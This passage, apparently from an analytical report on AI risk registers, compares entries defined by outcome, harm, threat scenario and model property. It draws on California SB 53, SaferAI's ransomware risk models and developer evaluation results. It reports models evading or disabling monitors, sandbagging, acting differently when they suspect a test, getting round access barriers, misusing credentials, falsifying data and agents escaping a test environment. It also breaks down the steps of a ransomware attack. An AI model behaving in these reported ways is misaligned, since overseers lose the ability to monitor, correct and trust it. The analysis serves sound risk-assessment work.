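Meta argues that outcomes make better anchors because they are "more stable and enduring" than the capabilities of any particular model. The argument has some merit, since models gain new skills every few months while the severity of a mass-casualty attack stays the same. In a register of harms, a new skill is added to an existing row as another cause or piece of evidence, so the register doesn't have to be reorganised. Meta accepts that it may have to add or remove outcomes as its understanding improves.

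Meta's own outcomes have changed quickly, though. In the first version, Cyber 1 was the automated end-to-end compromise of a corporate network protected to best-practice standards. Fourteen months later it covers environments with typical security, and the model only has to contribute substantially. The change log lists the looser standard of contribution as a key change, but not the move to typical security. By contrast, OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 capability wording in September 2026. Comparing two companies proves little, but the part of Cyber 1 that changed was the description of the attack. Meta's outcomes include such descriptions as well as harms, and only the harms are stable.

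Loss of control is a harder test of the argument. Meta defines it as people no longer being able to steer, change, contain or switch off AI systems that could have a large effect on the world, with no feasible way of regaining that power. Meta lists two failures under this heading, losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. It chose them because many paths to catastrophe pass through the failure of the same few controls. It does not try to list the resulting catastrophes, because many may not be reasonably foreseeable, but assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow.

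Neither failure is a harm. On ISO's chain they are controls that have stopped working, and a broken monitor injures nobody by itself. The tests fit this earlier link:

| Outcome | First tests | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of ability to evaluate | Completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more; changing its benchmark performance selectively when testers try to elicit this | Doing the research work of a senior engineer at Meta; recognising a test and adapting to look compliant, without detection |
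| Loss of ability to monitor | Carrying out a competing side task with little loss of performance on the main one | Identifying the monitor and then evading or disabling it, without detection |

A model that passes any of the first tests goes on to the harder ones. Meta also measures propensities here. Its cyber tests mostly leave them out because an attacker supplies the intent. Its example criteria are at least 40% on MASK, an honesty test, and at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which tests for harmful behaviour by agents under pressure. Muse Spark 1.0 scored 47.7% on Agentic Misalignment, and version 1.1 scored 1.1%. Meta rated version 1.1 "moderate or lower" for loss of control because it lacked the necessary combination of capabilities and propensities, even though its score on a situational awareness test had risen from 29.3 to 55.1.

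Tracking the controls is sensible, but it gives up the stability that Meta claims for outcomes, because evaluations and monitors are a developer's current methods and may have to be replaced as models improve. Defining an entry by its outcome works when someone can name the final harm in advance. Otherwise, the entry is defined by an earlier step in the causal chain.

### Harm as a legal unit

Lawmakers who use harm as a unit have to put a number on it. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers enacted in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" partly by size. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The damage must come from a single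 incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The number of people who must be harmed is a drafting choice. An earlier California draft set it at more than 100, according to an Assembly committee analysis. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Meta gives no figure. An attack on hospitals that killed 60 patients would exceed California's current threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

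Under SB 53, a harm must be large enough and must also arise by a listed route. On a lay reading, none of the three invented cases clearly qualifies. In cases A and B, people direct the attack, so the cyberattack route seems not to apply, however many patients are harmed. In case C, the agents act without supervision and escape their developer's control, so two routes apply, but the damage to one company is probably too small. The risk behind case C might still count if a similar escape could foreseeably do damage on the statutory scale.

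The law also excludes some risks, such as those from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a similar form. It relies on capabilities for evidence. According to AGORA's text, it requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

### Catalogues of harm

A developer that wants a longer list of harms can use *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which extracted risks from published frameworks and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from discrimination to environmental damage. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The first version, released in August 2024, held about 770 risks from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

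The 1,725 entries overlap because the researchers recorded each framework's categories as its authors presented them, so the same danger can appear many times under different names. The categories the researchers sorted them into also overlap. AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or malicious actors, and the researchers filed each such risk under the one category that seemed most relevant. The subdomain "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which includes cyber-offence, is a risk source for another subdomain, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm".

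Slattery and colleagues found that some frameworks listed causes and others listed harms, and that no single scheme could hold both. They ended up classifying risks in two ways, by domain and by whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

The repository works better as a checklist. It cannot serve as a register because it does not record likelihood, severity or the interactions between risks. On average, the source frameworks covered only eight of the 24 subdomains, and just 7% mentioned risks from interactions between AI systems, which matter to anyone testing teams of agents.

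Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, give a reason to want the longer list. Their first draft defined its categories of malicious use by capability. After workshops with outside experts, they added discrimination, socioeconomic disruption and other harms that can build up even if the model has no dangerous skills. Tests of hacking or biology skills would not detect a model that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants. Their final eight categories still overlap, as they acknowledge, and still include model autonomy and deception, which are not harms.

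### Borrowed evidence

No evaluation measures a harm directly, so the evidence field of a harm entry contains results from earlier in the causal chain, mostly from the same capability tests that a capability entry would use. A model that gets through a practice network has shown that it can do part of a threat scenario, but Meta notes that the path to a catastrophe also involves numerous elements outside the model. Meta therefore overstates what its tests show when it writes that by testing whether its model can contribute to a threat scenario, "we measure how our model can realize an outcome".

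Other industries can set outcome-based thresholds more reliably because they have records. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) gives the example of aviation, where regulators can use past data and well-understood faults to set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Frontier AI has little history, its failures may be new, and its effects depend on complicated interactions with society. The Frontier Model Forum sees outcome-based thresholds as a possible link between capability and risk.

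Some records exist for common harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker, for example, classifies reported AI incidents by type and severity of harm. A developer could use such reports to make a rough starting estimate of the rate of fraud, allowing for the many unreported cases, but they would be of very little help in estimating the rate of mass casualties.

The evidence for mitigations is also indirect. BioTIER tests how models handle dangerous biology questions. Meta's illustrative acceptance criterion for this test is at least 80% refusals or safe responses in ordinary use and 40% under typical attacks, so a model could give unsafe answers to most of the attackers' questions and still pass. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 97.7% in ordinary use. But a refusal rate does not measure how much the chance of a biological attack has fallen, so rating the residual risk "moderate or lower" remains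 a judgement.

### The three cases as harm entries

The cases shared one row in the capability register but need three rows here. The illustrative entries below use the harms themselves rather than Meta's outcomes, which would put cases A and B together under Cyber 1.

| Field | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Hospitals cannot treat patients | A region loses electricity | An outside company loses data and service |
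| Cause | Criminals with an ordinary account | A state-linked group | The developer's own agents |
| Consequence | Delayed care, injury, death | Homes, water pumps and hospitals fail together | Leaked records, lost business |
| Likelihood | No figure; past ransomware attacks give a starting rate | No figure; few precedents | No figure; a similar incident in 2026 |
| Severity | High, and higher if many groups attack | Very high | Moderate for one company |
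| Mitigations | Refusals, account bans; backups and patched login software at hospitals | Monitoring, protection of weights; early access for grid defenders | Isolation, monitoring of agents; fast warning to the victim |
| Evidence | Cyber tests; records of past attacks | Cyber tests; studies of time saved by experts | Containment tests; agent logs |
| Owner | Developer for its safeguards; hospitals for theirs | Developer for its safeguards; grid operator for its own | Developer |
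| Status | Open | Open | Open |

Severity is easy to fill in when the entry is a harm, whereas a capability entry could only record the worst credible case. Likelihood and cause are harder. The cause field in case A lists one group, but an entry for hospital harm would have to cover every other way the harm could happen, including attacks that involve no AI. The developer needs to estimate how much its model adds to the total risk, and it can't get that estimate from tests on a practice network.

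Defining entries by harm improves the mitigations field most. A capability entry mainly leads developers to list measures on the model and the accounts that use it, while a harm entry also leads them to list measures near the victim, such as backups. Meta already considers giving defenders, such as major software providers and open-source projects, earlier or wider access to a model with strong cyber skills. However, a developer can list a hospital's backups as a mitigation but cannot make the hospital maintain them.

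Meta's wording fits case B better than OpenAI's High threshold, because Cyber 1 covers attacks that take much less time or money than before, even for experts. But the tests do not match this wording, because they mostly measure what the model can do alone.

Case C has no natural place in Meta's list. The nearest outcome is loss of the ability to monitor, but its scenarios involve a model that evades or sabotages a monitor, whereas in case C there was often nobody watching. Meta discusses loss of the ability to contain AI as an emerging scenario that needs more research before Meta can rate models on it. A model could therefore be rated "moderate or lower" for loss of control and still break out of its test environment.

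## Entries defined by a threat actor's scenario

A scenario entry describes a certain kind of attacker using a certain method against a certain kind of target, and the resulting loss. Meta uses scenarios like this to connect its outcomes to tests, but its rows are the outcomes. If each scenario has its own row, the entry covers the whole chain from risk source to harm, as NIST's row for the unprotected cable does. Likelihood and severity then refer to the same events, so it makes sense to multiply them.

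The most detailed public work of this kind comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine scenarios in which criminals or states use AI to attack computer networks. Neither paper is about registers, but each scenario could serve as an entry.

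### From 560 combinations to nine

The actors come from a five-level scale of operational capacity (OC) by RAND, a US research institute. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million, and OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The targets come from American and British lists of critical infrastructure sectors. The list of methods, which SaferAI calls vectors, starts from a study of real attempts to use AI in attacks.

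Combining these lists gives 560 possible scenarios, according to the methodology paper. It does not show the sum, but five levels of actor, the sixteen sectors on the US list and seven types of attack would produce that number. For the cyber models, Murray and colleagues grouped the sectors into four types of target. They also replaced single attack types with fuller sequences, since phishing, for example, is only one step of an attack. They then cut the list on four grounds:

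- Prevalence: they favoured attacks that have been common in the past.
- Realism: they dropped combinations such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.
- Expected uplift: they kept a scenario only if AI should noticeably raise the chance of success, the number of attacks or the size of target within reach.
- Duplication: they dropped scenarios very similar to others.

Four cybersecurity experts helped them refine the list over several rounds.

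| Actor | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing, then changing the payment details on an invoice |
| OC2 | Small and mid-sized organisations with valuable data | Bought passwords, data theft, extortion |
| OC2 | Small and mid-sized firms | Phishing to steal passwords for resale |
| OC3 | Banks, telecoms and online companies | Flooding a service with traffic |
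| OC3 | Small enterprise | Flaw in a public web application, then ransomware |
| OC3 | Large enterprise | The same |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure, such as a regional electricity distributor | Moving from office computers to control systems, then sabotage |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure, such as a multi-state electricity company | The same |
| OC5 | Large defence contractor | Malware that keeps rewriting itself, theft of designs |

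The ransomware and infrastructure scenarios come in pairs, one with a smaller target and one with a larger target, to show whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

### The formula and a worked example

SaferAI measures risk as expected harm per year:

R = N × F × P × D

N is the number of actors attempting this kind of attack, F is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage in US dollars from each success. P is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the chance that the attacker completes one step after completing the previous one. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines.

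The modellers first estimate a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. For ransomware against small enterprises, they started with about 700 affiliates, the groups that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They judged that about 200 of these were OC3 teams. Of those, 40% would target firms of this size, 40% of that group would both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those would get in through a software flaw. That left about ten groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40. Three ways of estimating attempts per group gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the modellers settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

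They set the two preparatory steps, finding a target and obtaining tools, at 100%. The table shows the other steps, each with one defensive measure discussed in the cyber report.

| Step | Chance of success without AI | Plausible range | A measure that acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get in through a web application | 60% | 25–90% | Prompt patching |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | A list of permitted programs |
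| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | Multi-factor login |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% | Monitoring for internal scans |
| Move between machines | 65% | 50–80% | Dividing the network into segments |
| Collect valuable data | 90% | 75–95% | Encrypting stored files |
| Keep control of the malware | 90% | 80–100% | Filtering outgoing traffic |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% | Blocking uploads of sensitive files |
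| Encrypt the victim's systems | 80% | 60–90% | Offline backups |

Multiplying the most likely values gives about a 6% chance of success per attempt. This figure and the calculations that follow are illustrations, not SaferAI's results. Ten groups making 200 attempts each a year would succeed about 130 times. SaferAI estimates that about 30% of such victims pay, which gives 38 ransoms. At the $100,000 that these groups hope for, the ransoms come to almost $4 million, before the victims' recovery costs. If AI raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 75%, the total would rise by half.

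P could be anywhere from about 0.1%, if every step is at the bottom of its range, to about 43%, if every step is at the top. Both extremes are unlikely, so the modellers use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values to build up a distribution of possible totals.

### Where benchmark scores and expert judgement enter

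The modellers next estimate how the factors change when attackers have AI. SaferAI uses the term "key risk indicator" for a measurement that serves as indirect evidence of risk. The modellers looked at two dozen cyber benchmarks and chose two as indicators. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The modellers ranked the tasks by difficulty and assigned one benchmark to each factor.

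Benchmark scores don't measure how often a criminal would succeed, so experts have to estimate this from the scores. Each expert estimates the chance that a particular group completes a particular step if a given task is the hardest the AI can solve. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss their answers with the help of professional forecasters and estimate again.

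The small-enterprise ransomware model has ten factors to re-estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert makes 50 judgements per round. To limit the work, the modellers left out any step with a baseline of 85% or more, because AI could add little to it. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

Even so, they had the resources to use human experts for only this one scenario. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented security specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

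### The results and their uncertainty

Murray and colleagues estimated risk at the level of the best AI in October 2025, when the top scores they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Expected harm was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional rise in amateur phishing. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The evidence that AI opens up larger targets was weak for ransomware and mixed for infrastructure.

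Expected harm fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large enterprises and state espionage. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, but part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of actors, the method uses a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. With invented values of 1, 10 and 40, for example, the mean is 13.5. If a more confident estimator keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the limits to 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10, which lowers the estimated risk by about a quarter. The simulated experts did often give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

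Where human and simulated experts estimated the same scenario, their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' quantities were up to 70% lower. Across the whole scenario, the human experts expected far greater increases in risk, in places more than ten times as large. The human experts also grew less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, as one would expect of people guessing about systems nobody has seen. The simulated experts showed no such pattern, and sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI.

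Murray and colleagues suggest using the figures to compare and rank risks, and advise against basing decisions on the exact values. This is sound advice, and the figures are also out of date. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has since come close to a perfect score on Cybench, so the hypothetical AI that saturates the benchmark is now closer to current models than the 2025 "state of the art" is. Cybench is no longer a suitable indicator because the method requires indicators that current models have not saturated.

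### How finely to divide a scenario

The modellers could have split each step much further. According to Murray and colleagues, experts find narrow questions easier, a narrow step can match a particular benchmark, and a detailed model shows which step holds attackers back. But dividing a step means naming the routes through it, and some real routes will be missing. An expert who estimates whether a state's hackers will get into a network takes all the routes into account, even those nobody has listed. Experts who estimate the parts separately may also picture different attacks, and the combined figure may then describe no attack that could happen. Detailed models also take time, and one model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

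SaferAI's rules are meant to balance these considerations. A step goes into the model only if its failure would stop the attack. The ransomware model leaves out persistence (keeping access after a restart) because a fast attacker can manage without it. It also leaves out evading defences, because the other steps already reflect how well the attacker does that.

The modellers divide a step into techniques only if AI would help with some techniques more than others, and they include only essential techniques. They leave a step whole if it nearly always succeeds, or if nobody knows which of many methods the attacker would choose. In the ransomware model, they divide only the last step, where AI might help with the messages that pressure a victim to pay but would help little with the encryption.

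Keeping models small also limits the number of possible correlations to account for. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that a model with five factors has ten pairs that might be correlated, while one with ten factors has 45. Most current models assume the factors are independent, which is hard to defend because an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. SaferAI accounts for some of this dependence by making each estimate depend on the benchmark score and on success in the previous step, but it still treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success. In practice, easier attacks would attract more criminals.

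A register can use coarser steps than a statistical model. A reasonable rule, though not one from these papers, is to divide a step only when its parts would need different mitigations or different owners.

### Evidence that fits the actor

A scenario entry calls for tests of what the model can do for a particular actor, with that actor's skill, tools and access, whereas a capability entry calls for tests of the most it can do for anyone. The EU's Code of Practice applies this idea to elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities. It requires that providers at least match the realistic elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the scenario, as well as the context in which the providers expect people to use the model.

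In case A, testers would therefore use an ordinary account with refusals switched on and try the jailbreaks that criminals share. In case B, they should assume patient specialists who build their own tools and might steal the model's weights and train its refusals away. Testing the same model can produce quite different evidence for the two entries. A developer who underrates the actor may test too gently, so the entry should record what testers assumed about the actor.

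Setting matters as well as skill. In March 2026, a taskforce of the EU's AI Office asked that tests for harmful manipulation reflect the scenario's setting. For example, a test in which the model argues one point in one conversation provides little evidence about a scenario in which a network of fake accounts befriends voters over several weeks. Jackson and colleagues report broad agreement at their workshop that benchmarks should be tailored to particular scenarios, and they welcome the move towards more realistic tests such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

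SaferAI's own cyber models do not yet distinguish between actors in this way. They treat every attacker as having full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, because jailbreaks were still working in 2025. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an actor gets unrestricted access, which will matter more as safeguards improve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which extends the method to biological risks, moves in this direction by basing its estimates of expected harm on deployment conditions as well as capability.

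### Mitigations at single steps

Because the probabilities of success at each step multiply, halving any one of them halves the expected harm if nothing else changes. The defender can choose the step where this is easiest. When a step has alternative routes, blocking one may not halve the chance of success. If either of two independent routes is enough and the attacker can try both, the chance of success is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). Two routes with a 50% chance each give 75%. Blocking one lowers this to 50%, which reduces the expected harm by only a third.

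The developer's measures affect different parts of the formula from the victim's. Account bans reduce the number of actors who have the model's help, and refusals can make particular steps harder. Neither can reduce the harm below the baseline, because these attackers were already active before they had AI. The developer's residual risk is the harm above the baseline that remains after its safeguards. A scenario entry can show this separately, whereas a harm entry for "hospitals cannot treat patients" combines it with the baseline.

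To record whether a mitigation is strong enough, SaferAI's wider risk management framework pairs each key risk indicator with a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. When the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator has to reach a matching one. For case A, an illustrative pair would be:

- Risk indicator: whether the model, with the tools of an ordinary account, can get through a practice network built like a hospital's.
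- Control indicator: the share of such attempts that monitoring stops before the encryption step, when the testers are about as skilled as the criminals.

In Murray and colleagues' method, the developer sets the levels by starting from the total harm it will tolerate and working out this scenario's share. It then calculates how effective the safeguards must be to keep harm within that share, and measures whether they are. In a register, the risk indicator fits in the evidence field and the control indicator beside the mitigation. If a new model pushes the risk indicator past its level, the entry's status should change even if the safeguards are unchanged.

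### Objections to scenario entries

Nine scenarios are a small part of the 560, which are themselves a simplification. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, which is good enough for ranking mitigations but a poor basis for declaring a model safe. SaferAI replies that each scenario represents a wider family, so a set of them can cover much of the risk. That is plausible for ransomware, where attacks are much alike. But Murray and colleagues also admit that they often had to narrow a scenario so they could estimate it, and each narrowing makes the scenario less representative of its family.

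False precision is a more serious worry. A dollar figure looks like a measurement even when it rests on guesses, and when many guesses are multiplied together, small changes to them can change the total a lot. Murray and colleagues argue that explicit numbers at least let experts see exactly where they disagree, which a word like "significant" does not. They also tested their review process by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one person could spot altered baseline figures, not that anyone can predict the effect of a future AI.

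Jackson and colleagues suggest estimating to the nearest order of magnitude and comparing several models built on different assumptions. If the models give different totals but the same mitigation helps most in each, a developer can still act on the results. This is a good suggestion, although models that share an assumption can all give the same wrong answer. Several members of the group also worked on the SaferAI method, so their paper is not an entirely independent review of it.

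Scenario lists also depend on what people can imagine, and the rules for shortening them make this worse. The realism rule removes attacks on critical infrastructure by amateurs because amateurs generally cannot carry them out, but an AI that enabled such attacks would be among the most worrying developments. The formula also has trouble with attacks that nobody attempts today. N and F are zero, and multiplying them by anything still gives zero, so the modellers would have to invent the absolute numbers.

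Murray and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards familiar scenarios, and mention AI agents as a possible new kind of actor. In December 2025 they thought the bias was acceptable for the next 12 months, because novel scenarios were probably a small part of the total. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident shows how quickly an omitted scenario can happen, although one incident does not show that they were wrong about the total.

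### The three cases as scenario entries

The entries below are illustrative. A list built only on hostile actors has no row for case C, so the last column shows what that row would look like if the actor could be an AI.

| Field | Case A | Case B | Case C, if an AI can be the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Unskilled criminals hold a hospital network to ransom through its remote-login software | A state-linked group enters a grid's control systems and cuts the power when it chooses | The developer's agents leave a test environment and break into a company |
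| Cause | Desire for money; the model supplies missing skill | Strategic advantage; the model saves experts' time | Pursuit of a test score; an overlooked route to the internet |
| Consequence | Delayed care, injury, death | Homes, water pumps and hospitals lose power | Leaked data, interrupted service |
| Likelihood | Actors × attempts × chance of success; baseline near zero for groups this unskilled | Same formula; few actors, little data on attempts | Test runs × chance of escape × chance of a break-in; no baseline |
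| Severity | High | Very high | Moderate |
| Mitigations | Login step: patching, refusals; encryption step: backups; all steps: account bans | Move to control systems: separate networks; all steps: monitoring, protection of weights | Escape: isolation; break-in: monitoring of agents |
| Evidence | Tests with an ordinary account on a hospital-like network | Tests with strong elicitation; studies of time saved by experts | Containment tests; agent logs |
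| Owner | Account enforcement team; hospital for its own measures | Security team; grid operator for its own measures | Research security team |
| Status | Open | Open | Missing until someone widens the list |

Case A resembles SaferAI's ransomware scenarios, which cover healthcare among other sectors. But those scenarios assume an OC3 team, while the criminals in case A have little skill of their own. The model adds new attackers, so the estimate depends mainly on N. SaferAI's simulated experts disagreed about this factor. Some thought that a lack of technical skill keeps most groups out, while others pointed to money, organisation and criminal contacts, which no model provides. SaferAI also measures damage in dollars, which fits case A badly because a patient's death would count only through its cost.

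Case B closely resembles SaferAI's two infrastructure scenarios, in which a state prepares access to an electricity company and waits for a crisis. The smaller attack cuts off tens of thousands of customers and the larger one about a million. For the larger attack, the simulated experts judged that the AI of 2025 could not yet help meaningfully with the sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to complete both benchmarks probably could. The formula is less suited to a group that would have succeeded without AI and now succeeds sooner. For that case, Murray and colleagues mention a better alternative, which measures how much AI reduces the cost of each bottleneck step.

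In case C, the developer would know the exact number of actors and attempts, because it starts every run itself. Murray and colleagues believe their method can extend to loss of control, though they note that such scenarios have no baseline in the usual sense. The difficulty is in estimating the chance that an agent will try to leave its environment at all. For criminals and states, modellers can draw on past behaviour and known motives, but for agents this chance depends on what the model tends to do when nobody is watching.

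## Entries defined by a model property such as deception

A register can give its own row to a model's tendency. One example is the inclination to leave a test environment, a tendency that is very important in case C. The entry then describes that tendency across users and tasks. Developers worry most about properties related to honesty.

| Property | What the entry claims | What a tester has to compare |
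|---|---|---|
| Deception | The model gives people a false picture of what it did, knows or intends | The model's account and a record of what happened |
| Sandbagging | The model scores lower on a test than it could | Its score and the best score that testers can draw out by other means |
| Test-dependent behaviour | The model behaves differently, usually better, when it suspects a test | Its conduct in tests and its conduct in real use |

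Deception is the easiest of these to check, because the tester can arrange to know the truth. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tasks that called for a web search but no search tool, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention this. Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. On coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into claiming work it had not done, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. Sandbagging is harder to check because nobody knows in advance what the true score should be. A comparison with real use has to wait until people are using the model.

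An entry defined by a model property such as deception doesn't specify a victim or attacker, so its severity is hard to rate. A model that falsely claims to have run a search may waste someone's afternoon, but one that falsely claims to have backed up a hospital's patient records could cause harm as severe as case A.

### Ability and tendency

A model may be very good at deceiving people but never do it unless asked, or it may deceive often but unconvincingly. Testers measure the ability by telling the model to deceive and seeing whether anyone notices. They measure the tendency by giving the model a motive or an opportunity to deceive, without telling it to, and counting how often it does.

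OpenAI's results for Astra move in opposite directions. The ability has grown. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without alerting monitors built to catch exactly that. It also has much more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. The tendency to misbehave, however, fell on most tests:

| What OpenAI counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
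|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Attempts to find another way after a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks on a planted, off-limits service during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments, in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour when repeating real coding tasks from OpenAI staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |

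Astra would look more dangerous than Sol if the register recorded only the ability, and safer if it recorded only the tendency, so the entry should include both figures. The tendency indicates how often a model misbehaves, and the ability indicates how reassuring it is when monitors find no misbehaviour.

Small rates also need to be multiplied by the amount of use. If Astra did a million coding tasks, for example, its 0.063% rate would mean about 630 serious incidents. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra took a service's secret credential and used it to read messages without asking. None of the flagged actions appeared to be part of a wider plan.

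Tendencies also depend heavily on the setting. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious action against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more explicitly ruled it out, this happened in 2 of 500. Because the rate changed thirtyfold with the wording of the rules, an entry that gives a rate without its conditions is of little use to the reader. For case C, the developer would need the rate under the rules its own engineers write.

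### Doubt about the other entries

A property such as deception can cause harm, as in case C. It can also weaken the evidence in every other row, because nearly all of that evidence comes from tests.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

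A simple calculation, which is not Apollo's, shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in a share s of runs, testers observe a rate of r(1 − s). When s is one half, r is twice the observed rate, so a tiny observed rate still means a tiny r. When s is 99%, r is a hundred times the observed rate. Testers can find only the suspicions that the model writes down in its reasoning, so these give a lower limit for s. OpenAI partly addressed this by excluding the coding tasks in which either model voiced a suspicion. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on the remaining tasks, but unvoiced suspicions remain a problem.

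Sandbagging similarly makes capability tests less informative. Suppose, again with invented figures, that testers think a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous skill. A model without the skill always fails the test, and a model with it fails one time in ten because the testers did not draw the skill out. After a failed test, the chance that the model has the skill is about 9%. If a model with the skill would also fail on purpose half the time, that chance is about 35%.

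Deception casts doubt on reassuring results, namely failed capability tests, high refusal rates and good behaviour under temptation. A successful test still establishes that a model has a skill, so Astra's Critical cyber rating would stand whatever was found about its honesty. The table applies this to the three cases, with illustrative classifications.

| Case | Is the property a cause? | Evidence it weakens | Evidence that still holds |
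|---|---|---|---|
| A, hospital ransom | No; the criminals supply the intent | Refusal rates, if the model refuses more often when it suspects a test | Successful hacking tests; records of real abuse |
| B, power grid | No; the state-linked group supplies the intent | Low scores on substation control software; studies in which the model saves experts little time | Successful hacking tests; unusual patterns of account activity |
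| C, escaped agents | Yes | Tests in which agents respect limits or fail to escape; the agents' own reports of their work | Engineers' inspection of the network; logs that agents cannot alter |

Deception would weaken the assessment of case A least, because the model has already demonstrated the skill that case depends on. In case B, the model has also demonstrated general hacking skill, but the developer may be relying on a low score to judge whether it can help with control software. Deception would weaken the assessment of case C most, because if agents could escape but held back during a containment test, the barrier would look stronger than it is. The row for deception itself has the same weakness, since testers would also find no deception if the model deceived them well.

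### How developers record properties

Two of OpenAI's Research Categories, Sandbagging and Undermining Safeguards, cover properties of this kind. They affect how OpenAI treats the Tracked Categories, as the second role of a property would suggest. If a model sandbags, OpenAI can find a test that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. If a model that has reached High or Critical in any Tracked Category can or does undermine its safeguards, the argument that those safeguards are sufficient must hold despite this.

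Both definitions refer to "ability and propensity". Taken literally, they would exclude a model that sandbags expertly on request but never unprompted, although such a model should surely count. The response to Undermining Safeguards uses the better wording, "capability and/or propensity".

In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it wrote for regulators in 2026, deception appears under loss of control, with three tiers:

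- Tier 1: the model deceives only in narrow situations where testers prompt it heavily.
- Tier 2: it can reliably avoid detection across a variety of evaluation methods.
- Tier 3: monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

These tiers grade only ability, so a model with a strong tendency to deceive but little skill at it would stay in a low tier. They also combine deception with skill at ordinary work. Tier 2 requires both the ability to hide and performance broadly equal to a human expert's on long projects, so a model with only one of these has no obvious place. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

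Google DeepMind (2025) set levels of what it calls instrumental reasoning for models that might undermine human control. It tests for the first level by measuring stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested).

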